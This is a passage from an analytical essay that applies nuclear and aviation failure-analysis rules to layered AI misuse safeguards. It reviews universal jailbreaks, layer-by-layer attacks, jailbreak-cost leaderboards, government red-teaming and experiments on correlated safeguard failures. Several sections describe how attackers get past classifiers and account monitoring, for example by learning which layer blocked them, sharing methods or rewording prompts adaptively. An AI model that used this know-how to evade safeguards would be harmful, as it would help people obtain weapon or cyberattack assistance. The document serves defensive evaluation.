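The criterion's larger gap is common-cause failure. It requires a design to withstand one added failure and its consequences, so two identical pumps pass even if the same maintenance mistake would stop both. Basic and Vrbanic list fire, flood and human intervention as other causes that could defeat a system designed to survive any single failure. In their 1971 general design criteria, US regulators listed simultaneous, non-random failures of redundant parts among the matters they had not finished addressing.

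Experience since then suggests that the gap matters. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) concludes from operating records and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the time safety systems are unavailable. It also describes a recurring disagreement with plant operators. After one generator fails, for example, the operator tests its twin, finds that it works, and concludes that the failure was isolated. The NRC rejects this reasoning because, if poor maintenance procedures caused the failure, the same procedures apply to the twin, which may not have failed yet.

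### Software shared by every backup

Digital control systems made the problem harder. If a reactor's redundant protection channels all run the same program, an unusual plant condition can trigger the same bug in every channel at once. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, classes such failures as "beyond design basis", a category for events that regulators judge too unlikely for full treatment in the design. Single failures, by contrast, are likely to occur at some point in a plant's life. The applicant still has to analyze shared software faults, but can use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones required in the ordinary safety analysis.

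Testing could rule out a shared bug if it covered everything the software might do. The NRC considers that possible only for a few relatively simple designs. From 1993 its policy therefore relied on diversity. If a shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed another means of doing that job, or of doing a different job that would keep the reactor safe. The backup could be manual and didn't have to meet the full standards for safety equipment, but it had to be unlikely to suffer from the same fault. (How far separately written programs fail separately is a matter for experiment, which a later section takes up.)

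The NRC staff's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076, 2022) proposed more flexibility, and the commissioners approved it with edits in May 2023. An applicant must still examine each possible shared fault. It can then provide a diverse backup, justify another measure that prevents the fault or limits its effects, or show that the fault adds little risk. If the fault matters and the other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide the diverse backup.

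In the risk argument, the applicant uses a deliberately high probability of software failure instead of estimating the real one. As an invented example, suppose a certain accident happens once in a million years. Even if the software always failed when it happened, the shared fault would add at most one in a million per year to the risk. The staff accept this kind of bound. For the most important systems, they won't accept a claim that good design practices have made the shared fault less probable, because there is too little experience to support a number.

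The staff were also unwilling to let a risk argument replace the manual controls. Their proposal required controls and displays in the main control room, separate from the digital system, so that operators could perform critical functions such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked for a risk-based alternative to this requirement as well. The staff replied that without the separate controls a shared software fault could leave the operators unable to act, though a plant could still apply for an exemption.

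The NRC also lacks a trusted measure of how different two systems are. One of its reports offers a method for scoring diversity, but nobody has benchmarked it, and NRC reviewers should not accept the score as the sole justification.

### Is a fixed count the right test?

Because order is only a rough guide to risk, a single-failure rule can require costly backups against negligible risks and miss more likely combinations of failures. The nuclear record on common causes shows that these combinations matter. Too much caution about single parts can also do harm. Basic and Vrbanic note a warning in international guidance that overly pessimistic assumptions can lead to constraints that make components less reliable. Similarly, the FAA accepts a longer wait between checks for latent failures if more frequent checks would mean complicated work beside the runway, where mechanics are more likely to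 make mistakes.

The FAA keeps both tests, so a likely pair of failures still breaks the probability limit. The NRC has slowly moved further from counting failures. Its staff explored replacements in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005). The NRC's advisers agreed that it was too early to choose one and wanted to know whether the benefit would justify the work. In 2006 the NRC made the question part of its plans for a new set of licensing rules, Part 53. Marshall and Camacho (2026) reported in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* that the final version appeared in March 2026 as a separate route for advanced reactors. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, says in *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* that Part 53 departs from the single-failure criterion and lets developers use risk measures suited to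 their design.

Replacing the count of failures with a calculated risk is reasonable where the probabilities are well known, as they are for pumps and valves, which have decades of failure records. Shared software faults lack such records, and the NRC still won't give credit for an estimated improvement there. AI safeguards are much more like the software than the pumps, so the case for using calculated risk for them is weak for now.

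### Faults that search for weaknesses

Under the FAA's burden of proof, R, I and O would count as one failure unless the developer could show that refusal training and the two classifiers fail independently. Without that evidence, the cut set {R, I, O, M} would have order two, even if no one had found a jailbreak. {W}, the leak of the weights, would fail the single-failure test unless the developer could break it into steps shown to be independent. The NRC's point about the working twin also applies, because a classifier that catches one attack on refusal training may still share refusal training's weakness to a later one.

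Developers could also borrow the high assumed value by setting the probability of a shared jailbreak to 1 instead of the invented 0.02, so they don't have to estimate it. With the other figures unchanged, the attacker then succeeds about 1 time in 10 instead of about 3 times in 1,000, and account monitoring provides nearly all of the remaining protection. If monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing, the latent-plus-one rule suggests asking how long it has been broken.

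The probabilities carry over less well, because these rules deal with accidental faults rather than deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of an external event includes gusts, ice and birds but explicitly excludes sabotage. Under Branch Technical Position 7-19, NRC reviewers look at cybersecurity features only to check that they don't interfere with the safety system. Two independent faults on a plane coincide only by chance, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak can keep it secret and wait until monitoring is down, even though the two failures may be unrelated.

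The exemption for failures that no expert considers plausible would be dangerous for the same reason. Engineers can agree from long experience that a certain bracket will not snap, but agreement that nobody will find a way around a classifier is much weaker evidence, because people will be trying to. The FAA's treatment of ordinary icing is a better precedent. Its guidance assigns such icing a probability of 1 because the plane is meant to fly through it. A public chatbot is also certain to meet attackers, so its developer should assume an attack and count the further failures needed for harm to occur.

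## Universal jailbreaks that defeat several layers at once

An attacker who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon needs many answers, so one lucky prompt is of little use. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets harmful answers to most requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies compares it to a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful information. In the running example, the weapon project might take 20 answers, and an attacker without a universal jailbreak has to find a way past the safeguards for each one. If the attacker has a universal jailbreak, all 20 successes have the same cause, so they can appear in the fault tree as a single event, J.

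A jailbreak is "universal" if it works on nearly every request, even if it defeats only one layer. When experts attacked the biology safeguards of GPT-5.5 (April 2026), they eventually got harmful answers from the model, but OpenAI reports that a separate classifier identified the jailbreaks that mattered. In the tree, a method that defeats only refusal training is the event R, so the cut set {R, I, O, M} still has order four.

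A method can also defeat a layer only some of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With the blocking system switched off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, almost the same as its score without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0%, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI added more protections. A basic event either happens or doesn't, so the analyst has to decide how often a method must work before it counts as J.

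### When a jailbreak counts as one failure

Whether a jailbreak is one basic event or several depends on how many weaknesses it uses and on whether the attacker had to find them. (The leak of the weights, W, has order one however the jailbreak works, so the orders below leave it out.)

All four layers might share a weakness, for example if the developer built them from the same collection of harmful examples and that collection omits a whole class of toxins. One discovery would then defeat every layer, including account monitoring. We can call this event U, since J covers only refusal training and the two classifiers. The minimal cut set is {U}, which has order one. OpenAI tries to make shared weaknesses less likely by training its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests.

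Another attacker might find four unrelated weaknesses, one in each layer, and combine them into one set of instructions. That takes four discoveries, so the attacker's minimal cut set is {R, I, O, M}, with order four. But anyone who obtains the finished instructions only has to follow them, so for that person U is a single event and the order is one.

A developer who expects attackers to share their methods should use the lower count. Suppose each attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of finding each of the four weaknesses (again, an invented figure). One attacker then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding all four. If 30 attackers work alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.3%. If they share their findings, each weakness has to be found only once, and the group has about an 84% chance of finding all four.

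That calculation assumes the parts work together, but they don't always. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that some known techniques made the combinations that included them slightly less successful. Still, most of the techniques it combined came from research papers, public code and online forums, so attackers do share parts.

A jailbreak might instead defeat refusal training and both classifiers but leave a pattern of use that account monitoring can detect. This is J from the running example, and its minimal cut set is {J, M}, which has order two.

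| How the jailbreak works | Minimal cut set | Order |
|---|---|---|
| One weakness shared by all four layers | {U} | 1 |
| Four separate weaknesses, for the person who finds and combines them | {R, I, O, M} | 4 |
| The same finished method, for anyone who reuses it | {U} | 1 |
| Defeats R, I and O but not account monitoring | {J, M} | 2 |

To find out whether a successful jailbreak uses one weakness or four, the developer can remove parts of it and run what is left against each layer. If removing one part allows only the input classifier to catch the request, and removing another allows only the output classifier to catch it, the jailbreak probably combines separate weaknesses. If removing one part allows every layer to catch the request, the layers probably shared a weakness. Until the developer has run this test, the jailbreak would count as a single failure under the FAA's burden of proof.

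### Why effort can add instead of multiply

Layers can be completely independent and still give much less protection than multiplication suggests. Suppose refusal training and the two classifiers each let through 1 attempt in 1,000, and that a miss by one has no bearing on the others. An attacker who starts afresh each time, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about

1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000 attempts.

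An attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs about

1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 attempts.

The layers are equally good in both calculations, but the second attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt and can keep a method that beats one layer while working on the next.

When an attacker can solve the layers one at a time, the attempts add up, so a fourth layer of the same quality raises the total only from 3,000 to 4,000. For an attacker who has to start afresh each time, it would raise the total from a billion to a trillion. Repairing one of three layers also helps less than one might expect, because if the attacker's solutions to the other two still work, finding a new solution to the third takes about 1,000 attempts.

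Hiding which layer blocked an attempt makes the number of attempts needed multiply across some of the layers again, instead of adding. Suppose the attacker can recognise a refusal by the model, but the two classifiers give the same error message. The attacker can still get past refusal training separately in about 1,000 attempts, but then has to get past both classifiers at once, which takes about a million. The search is more than 300 times longer than it would be if the classifiers gave different messages.

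FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research organisation, tested this weakness with STACK, an attack that targets a safeguard pipeline layer by layer. STACK succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline on which standard attacks had a 0% success rate. The researchers still think layers help, and they advise developers not to let a refusal reveal which layer produced it.

The advice has limits, because developers also want to tell honest users why a request failed, and a vague error makes that harder. An employee or contractor who knows how the layers work could also give an attacker the missing information. A developer who relies on the billion-attempt figure should therefore treat a leak of that information as another basic event. A leak doesn't weaken the layers, but it reduces the number of attempts needed to find a way past them from a billion to thousands.

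### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the AI Security Leaderboard, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of several leading models. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

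They began with 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on their team built another 500. The requests came from a set of 360 harmful goals, 72 in each domain. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and half made the harmful purpose plain.

The researchers tested in stages because running every combination on every goal would have taken too many resources. They first tried each combination on eight goals per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of these moved on to 24 different goals from that domain, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on the full 72. To pass, an answer had to satisfy three automated graders, which checked whether it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected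 harmful details.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already found. The expert's jailbreaks did best in the same domains as the random combinations. The expert's jailbreaks were more likely to work in several domains, however, and the expert had not tailored them to any one model.

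The $58 average is the total spent on the model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, many of which may be minor variants of one another, so it isn't the cost of finding a first jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first reliable jailbreak, discounting near-duplicates and assuming that the attacker would screen each candidate on eight requests, then confirm a promising one on about a hundred. On that basis, the first jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the quick screen, Grok's range rises to between $719 and $954.

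These ranges leave out biology, the domain of the running example. According to the announcement, an attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with the expert's combinations. The expert had found ten for the older Grok 4.3, so Grok's biology safeguards seem to have improved while most of the others did not.

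A jailbreak that succeeds on three quarters of test requests, which is a high bar, may still not be enough for a weapon project. If the project needs 20 answers and each request has an independent 75% chance of success, the attacker has about a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 on the first try. With up to three independent tries per request, that chance rises to about 73%. Real tries are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, and each repeat adds to the activity that account monitoring could detect. The leaderboard therefore shows that a method is reusable, which is slightly less than J requires.

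The costs are also specific to FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them would have to build something similar, unless they found a working method online, in which case they might pay nothing. The large cost gap between models is more informative than any one figure, and gives attackers a good reason to try the weakest model first.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if the listed techniques, alone or combined, cannot reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with defences other companies already use. They treat failure as proof that a model's security is behind the state of the art, but they don't treat a pass as proof of security.

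### Why "none found" does not mean "none exists"

The zero counts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence of stronger safeguards, because the same combinations produced hundreds of jailbreaks for the other two models. They are much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

One reason is the size of the search. If 1,000 random draws contain no success, the true success rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, that means roughly 300,000 could work. Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning to get the $14,000 figure, calculating what an attacker would have to spend at the highest success rate their result could not rule out. This floor applies only to someone who searches the same pool in the same way.

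FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which require a new search for each model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave acknowledges that the test is not the hardest possible. That omission matters most for the best-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study, covers four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. It found that both models resisted most attacks, that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, and that disguises fixed in advance almost never worked. FAR.AI's test therefore left out the kind of attack most likely to succeed against Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and got the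 model to identify software vulnerabilities, although a single bypass is not necessarily a universal jailbreak.

The automated graders' errors are another reason for caution about the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes evenly across all methods, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be quite that even, since ten methods did pass in biology against Grok 4.3.

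Timm and colleagues argue that the missed jailbreaks don't change the ranking of the models, and the gap between 385 and none is too wide for grading errors to explain. A buyer choosing between models needs that ranking, but a developer building a fault tree needs to know whether J can happen at all, and even one missed jailbreak would change that answer.

### What AISI found in the same models

AISI, the government institute where Davies works, has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers and found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Davies also reports that, for some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not much more resistant, so Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on the safeguards.

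The most useful comparison is between two OpenAI models, because FAR.AI tested both and found no universal jailbreak in either. AISI's experts, however, developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

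AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and did not appear to reduce its skill. This answers a common objection to jailbreak tests, that a jailbroken model may perform poorly.

The two sets of results are compatible. AISI tested versions of GPT-5.6 before its release on July 9, and OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the released model the following week, using combinations of known techniques instead of experts who could adapt. Quite possibly, the fixes worked and FAR.AI's search would have missed the jailbreaks anyway. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make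 them take considerable time and effort to find.

OpenAI also gave AISI's testers information that an ordinary attacker lacks: the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges answers, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Because the verdicts show which layer has acted, an attacker who sees them can work on the layers one at a time, so the total effort is the sum of the effort for each layer rather than the product. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need much more than six hours. Developers still have good reason to give testers this access, because finding weaknesses quickly leaves more time to fix them and secrecy about the layers may not last.

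AISI's findings for these two models concern cyber safeguards, while the running example is about biology, where OpenAI's own figures suggest stronger protection. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber ones. A likely reason is that cybersecurity defenders and attackers do much of the same work, which makes them hard to tell apart. But a catch rate on a fixed set of cases doesn't show how a monitor will perform against someone looking for its mistakes.

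OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust, including over longer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about two in five of these requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, so the other layers probably provided much of the protection, although the two tests used different attacks. Astra's higher refusal rate makes R less likely, but it lowers the probability of J only if the attacks it now refuses include those that also get past the classifiers.

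### How much account monitoring still protects

If the attacker is skilled and patient, AISI's record is a good reason to assume J has happened. The cut set {J, M} then has a conditional order of one, because only M remains. The leaderboard doesn't test M, because FAR.AI scored only the text of the models' answers.

OpenAI's threat model for biology depends on this kind of protection. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to make that difficult. This supports defining the harm in the running example as all the detailed help, and it means a universal jailbreak is more dangerous than many single failures.

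Monitoring has the best chance of catching an attacker who is still searching for a universal jailbreak. About 1 in 16 of the random combinations that FAR.AI tried on Grok 4.5 was universal in some domain. An attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests would therefore send more than a hundred openly harmful requests before finding one, and about a hundred more to confirm it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the screening alone would take more than 400 requests. A monitoring system that can't detect an account doing this adds little protection. But someone who receives a finished method sends none of those requests, so monitoring has to detect the harmful project from questions that the other layers have let through.

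How well account monitoring works against a universal jailbreak depends on where it gets its information. OpenAI says that accounts reaching certain risk thresholds in its monitoring systems go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. If those thresholds depend mainly on how often the classifiers flag an account, a jailbreak that the classifiers miss also keeps the account below the thresholds. One event then defeats all four layers, and {J, M} becomes {J}. With the invented probabilities from the running example, the attacker's chance of success rises from about 3 in 1,000 to about 21 in 1,000. OpenAI says that it uses a variety of signals, so the dependence may be only partial, but its description of the process gives no detection rates.

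OpenAI has also connected Astra's layers in a way that helps the defender. When OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests from that account and the monitoring systems examine more context. An early warning can therefore make a jailbreak stop working before anyone bans the account. But the stricter settings apply only after OpenAI has identified the account as risky, so they add no protection if monitoring misses the attacker from the start.

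A developer could measure this dependence by replaying known universal jailbreaks through whole simulated projects and recording when, if ever, monitoring flags the account. The replay should leave out the failed attempts made while finding each jailbreak, which would make detection look easier than it is. If monitoring catches nine projects in ten before the attacker has all the detailed help, the invented value of 0.1 for M is about right even when J has happened. If it catches almost none, the developer should count M as part of the same failure as J.

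## Measurements of how often safeguards fail together

A developer who ran that replay would probably find that monitoring caught perhaps half of the jailbroken projects. M would then be neither independent of J nor part of the same failure. A list of cut sets has no entry for a partly shared failure, so the developer also needs a measure of how often two layers miss the same cases.

### The formula for two layers

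The usual measure is the correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the two layers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. With miss rates p1 and p2, the joint miss rate is

joint rate = p1 p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

The part before the plus sign is the multiplication argument, and the rest corrects it for the overlap. For two layers that each miss 1 case in 10, with a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives

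0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.036 = 0.046

So 46 harmful cases in 1,000 get past both layers, while multiplying their miss rates predicts 10. The second layer catches 90% of all harmful cases but only 54% of those that the first layer missed. It is still useful, because 100 cases in 1,000 would get through without it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) makes the same point about jailbreak defences: correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer, but the layer still helps if it blocks anything the first one admits.

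The correlation between two layers' misses can be low even when one layer misses everything the other misses. Suppose the strong layer in such a pair misses 1% of cases and the weak one misses 50%, including that 1%. The weak layer adds no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.10 because the two miss rates are so different.

The formula also covers only two layers, and the correlations between pairs don't determine the joint miss rate for three. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the share of cases that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 4.6%.

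### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often use a cruder model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. If a component fails with probability Q, then βQ of that is shared and (1 − β)Q is its own. For two layers,

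joint rate ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.4, this is 0.0036 + 0.04 = 0.0436, close to the 0.046 from the correlation formula. For two similar layers that rarely fail, β and ρ are nearly equal.

The beta-factor model becomes more pessimistic as layers are added, because it assumes the shared cause defeats all of them. Four layers with the same values would have a joint failure rate of about 0.04, so the third and fourth layers would add almost no protection. In a fault tree, the shared cause is a basic event that forms a cut set of order one.

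In the running example, refusal training fails with probability 0.118, and the jailbreak J accounts for 0.02 of that. The beta factor β is therefore about 0.17 for R, I and O, and the correlation between any two of them is about 0.15. This correlation comes from an event that, together with a monitoring failure, defeats all four layers, although a developer who measured 0.15 might well think it harmless.

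Nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced the beta factor with models that distinguish the failure of two components out of three from the failure of all three. An NRC handbook says the simpler beta-factor model may still be useful when information about common causes is limited, as it is for AI safeguards.

For industrial safety equipment, engineers can estimate β with a checklist of 37 questions in the international standard IEC 61508. The checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary, but even a rough value can greatly change the result. If each of two parts fails 1 time in 1,000 and β is 5%, both fail about 51 times in a million, compared with once if they are independent.

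### Separately written programs

The best-known test of whether failures are independent used N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This protects against bugs only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

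Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

Some of these failures occurred because programmers shared a misunderstanding. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson had analyzed involved programs from both.

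Two programs can also fail together without sharing any mistake, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out this idea using a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let b be the chance that one layer fails on a particular case and t the chance that another layer does. Even if the two layers fail independently on each individual case, over all cases

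joint rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative if each layer is strong where the other is weak, and the two layers then fail together less often than the product of their failure rates predicts.

Suppose two layers each catch all of the easiest 80% of harmful requests, and each independently misses half of the remaining 20%. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests, and both miss the same 5%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44, although the layers have no fault in common.

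A third layer of the same quality would cut the joint failure rate from 5% to 2.5%. But if the overlap came entirely from a shared fault, a third layer with that fault would leave the rate at 5%. Tests of two layers may give the same results in both cases, so they aren't enough to decide whether to add a third.

### The experiment with AI-written code

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI in place of the students. Combining five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 cases. The expected number was 115 if the programs failed independently.

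Using different tools and languages gave limited protection. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same geometry problem, deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

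Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with AI is useful. Much of the gain, though, came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which accounted for more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, the number fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups. Voting probably couldn't correct the geometry mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

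Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that would be expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When the same model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Mixing models helped, but varying the style of the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, than on ordinary ones.

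These experiments are only indirect evidence about safeguards, because majority voting among three programs fails when two are wrong, while a stack of safeguards fails only when every layer misses. But a developer who builds two classifiers from one model, changing only the instructions, has good reason to doubt that they will fail independently.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards directly. They protected two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, with seven layers:

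- a guard model, which is a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers
- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual patterns of characters
- two probes that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the answers

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack to request help with 100 harmful behaviours, such as writing malware. The attack added stock framing sentences to each request, kept the combinations that worked best and varied them over 30 rounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times and measured three quantities that people often confuse.

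| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | Whether the same harmful behaviours are reachable past each layer, when the attacker can write a different prompt for each |
| Shared prompts | Whether two layers fail on the same prompt, as the correlation formula requires |
| Assembled stack | What gets through when the attacker works against all the layers together |

How often two layers share a vulnerable behaviour can differ widely from how often a single prompt gets past both. For example, an attacker might get malware past the text filter with a smoothly written prompt and past the guard model with a disguised one. If each layer would have caught the prompt that got past the other, both layers are vulnerable on malware, but neither prompt gets past both.

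For shared behaviours, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 on Vicuna. These figures need a baseline before they can count as strong evidence of common weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards, and the correlation between two such runs averaged 0.620, because the attack succeeds easily on some behaviours and seldom on others. The correlation was below 1 mainly because the attack involves chance.

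Five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026. The baseline itself varied much more, from 0.564 to 0.658 depending on the two runs compared. So no pair clearly exceeds what the attack produces when there are no safeguards to share a weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then adjusted for how easily the attack elicited each behaviour from the unprotected model. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment reduced the average correlation by only 34%. The attack succeeded on about 15% of behaviours on that model, too few for a stable baseline.

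These results mainly reflect how little most of the layers did, so they don't establish that the layers are independent. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and between 72% and 75% of the time against five of the seven layers. If two layers stop almost nothing, the outcomes of attacks against them will agree about as much as the outcomes of two attacks on an unprotected model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 prompts to every layer, the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The experiment can't show whether two effective safeguards would share weaknesses.

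Without the guard model, the assembled stack let through 57% of the attempts on Vicuna. The predicted figure was 47%, calculated from the results for the separate layers by counting a behaviour as reachable only if it got past every layer. The best single layer let through 65%, so stacking all six helped, but less than predicted. All four assembled pairs also did worse than predicted, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

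Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance could explain much of it. Two attacks that each succeed 74% of the time on the unprotected model, with a correlation of 0.62, will both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. So even if both layers were useless, the prediction would imply that they stop about 7% of behaviours. The results for the two probes, which blocked none of the prompts the attacker had prepared against them, fit this explanation well. The prediction was that the pair would let through 67%, and the assembled pair let through 75%.

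Testing the layers separately made the stack look safer than it was, so developers need to attack the whole stack, as FAR.AI did with STACK. They should also measure how often the extra layers refuse harmless requests. The full stack of seven refused 83% of a set of such requests, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone, and many of those refusals came from layers that barely slowed the attacker.

### When the attacker changes method

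The guard model was the exception, reducing the attack's success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. The full stack reduced it to 2.3%, but the difference between 3% and 2.3% is too small to be reliable.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried another attacker, a language model that read each reply and rewrote its own prompt. It typically tested 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the original attacker. It did much better than the original attacker against the guard model, succeeding 19% of the time, but much worse against the other six layers. The guard model flagged the original attacker's stock framing sentences as an attempted jailbreak, but the new attacker could reword the request until it looked harmless.

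Of 300 attempts in each experiment, 55 succeeded against the guard model only with the new attacker, 6 only with the original one, and 3 with both. Someone using both methods would have succeeded on 64, or about 21%.

So a failure probability of 0.03 for this layer would be right for one attacker but six times too low for another. The cut set for all seven layers has order seven, but five of those layers are almost certain to fail under the original attack. Most of the protection depends on one layer whose failure rate the attacker can change.

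### Rules and AI judges for agent actions

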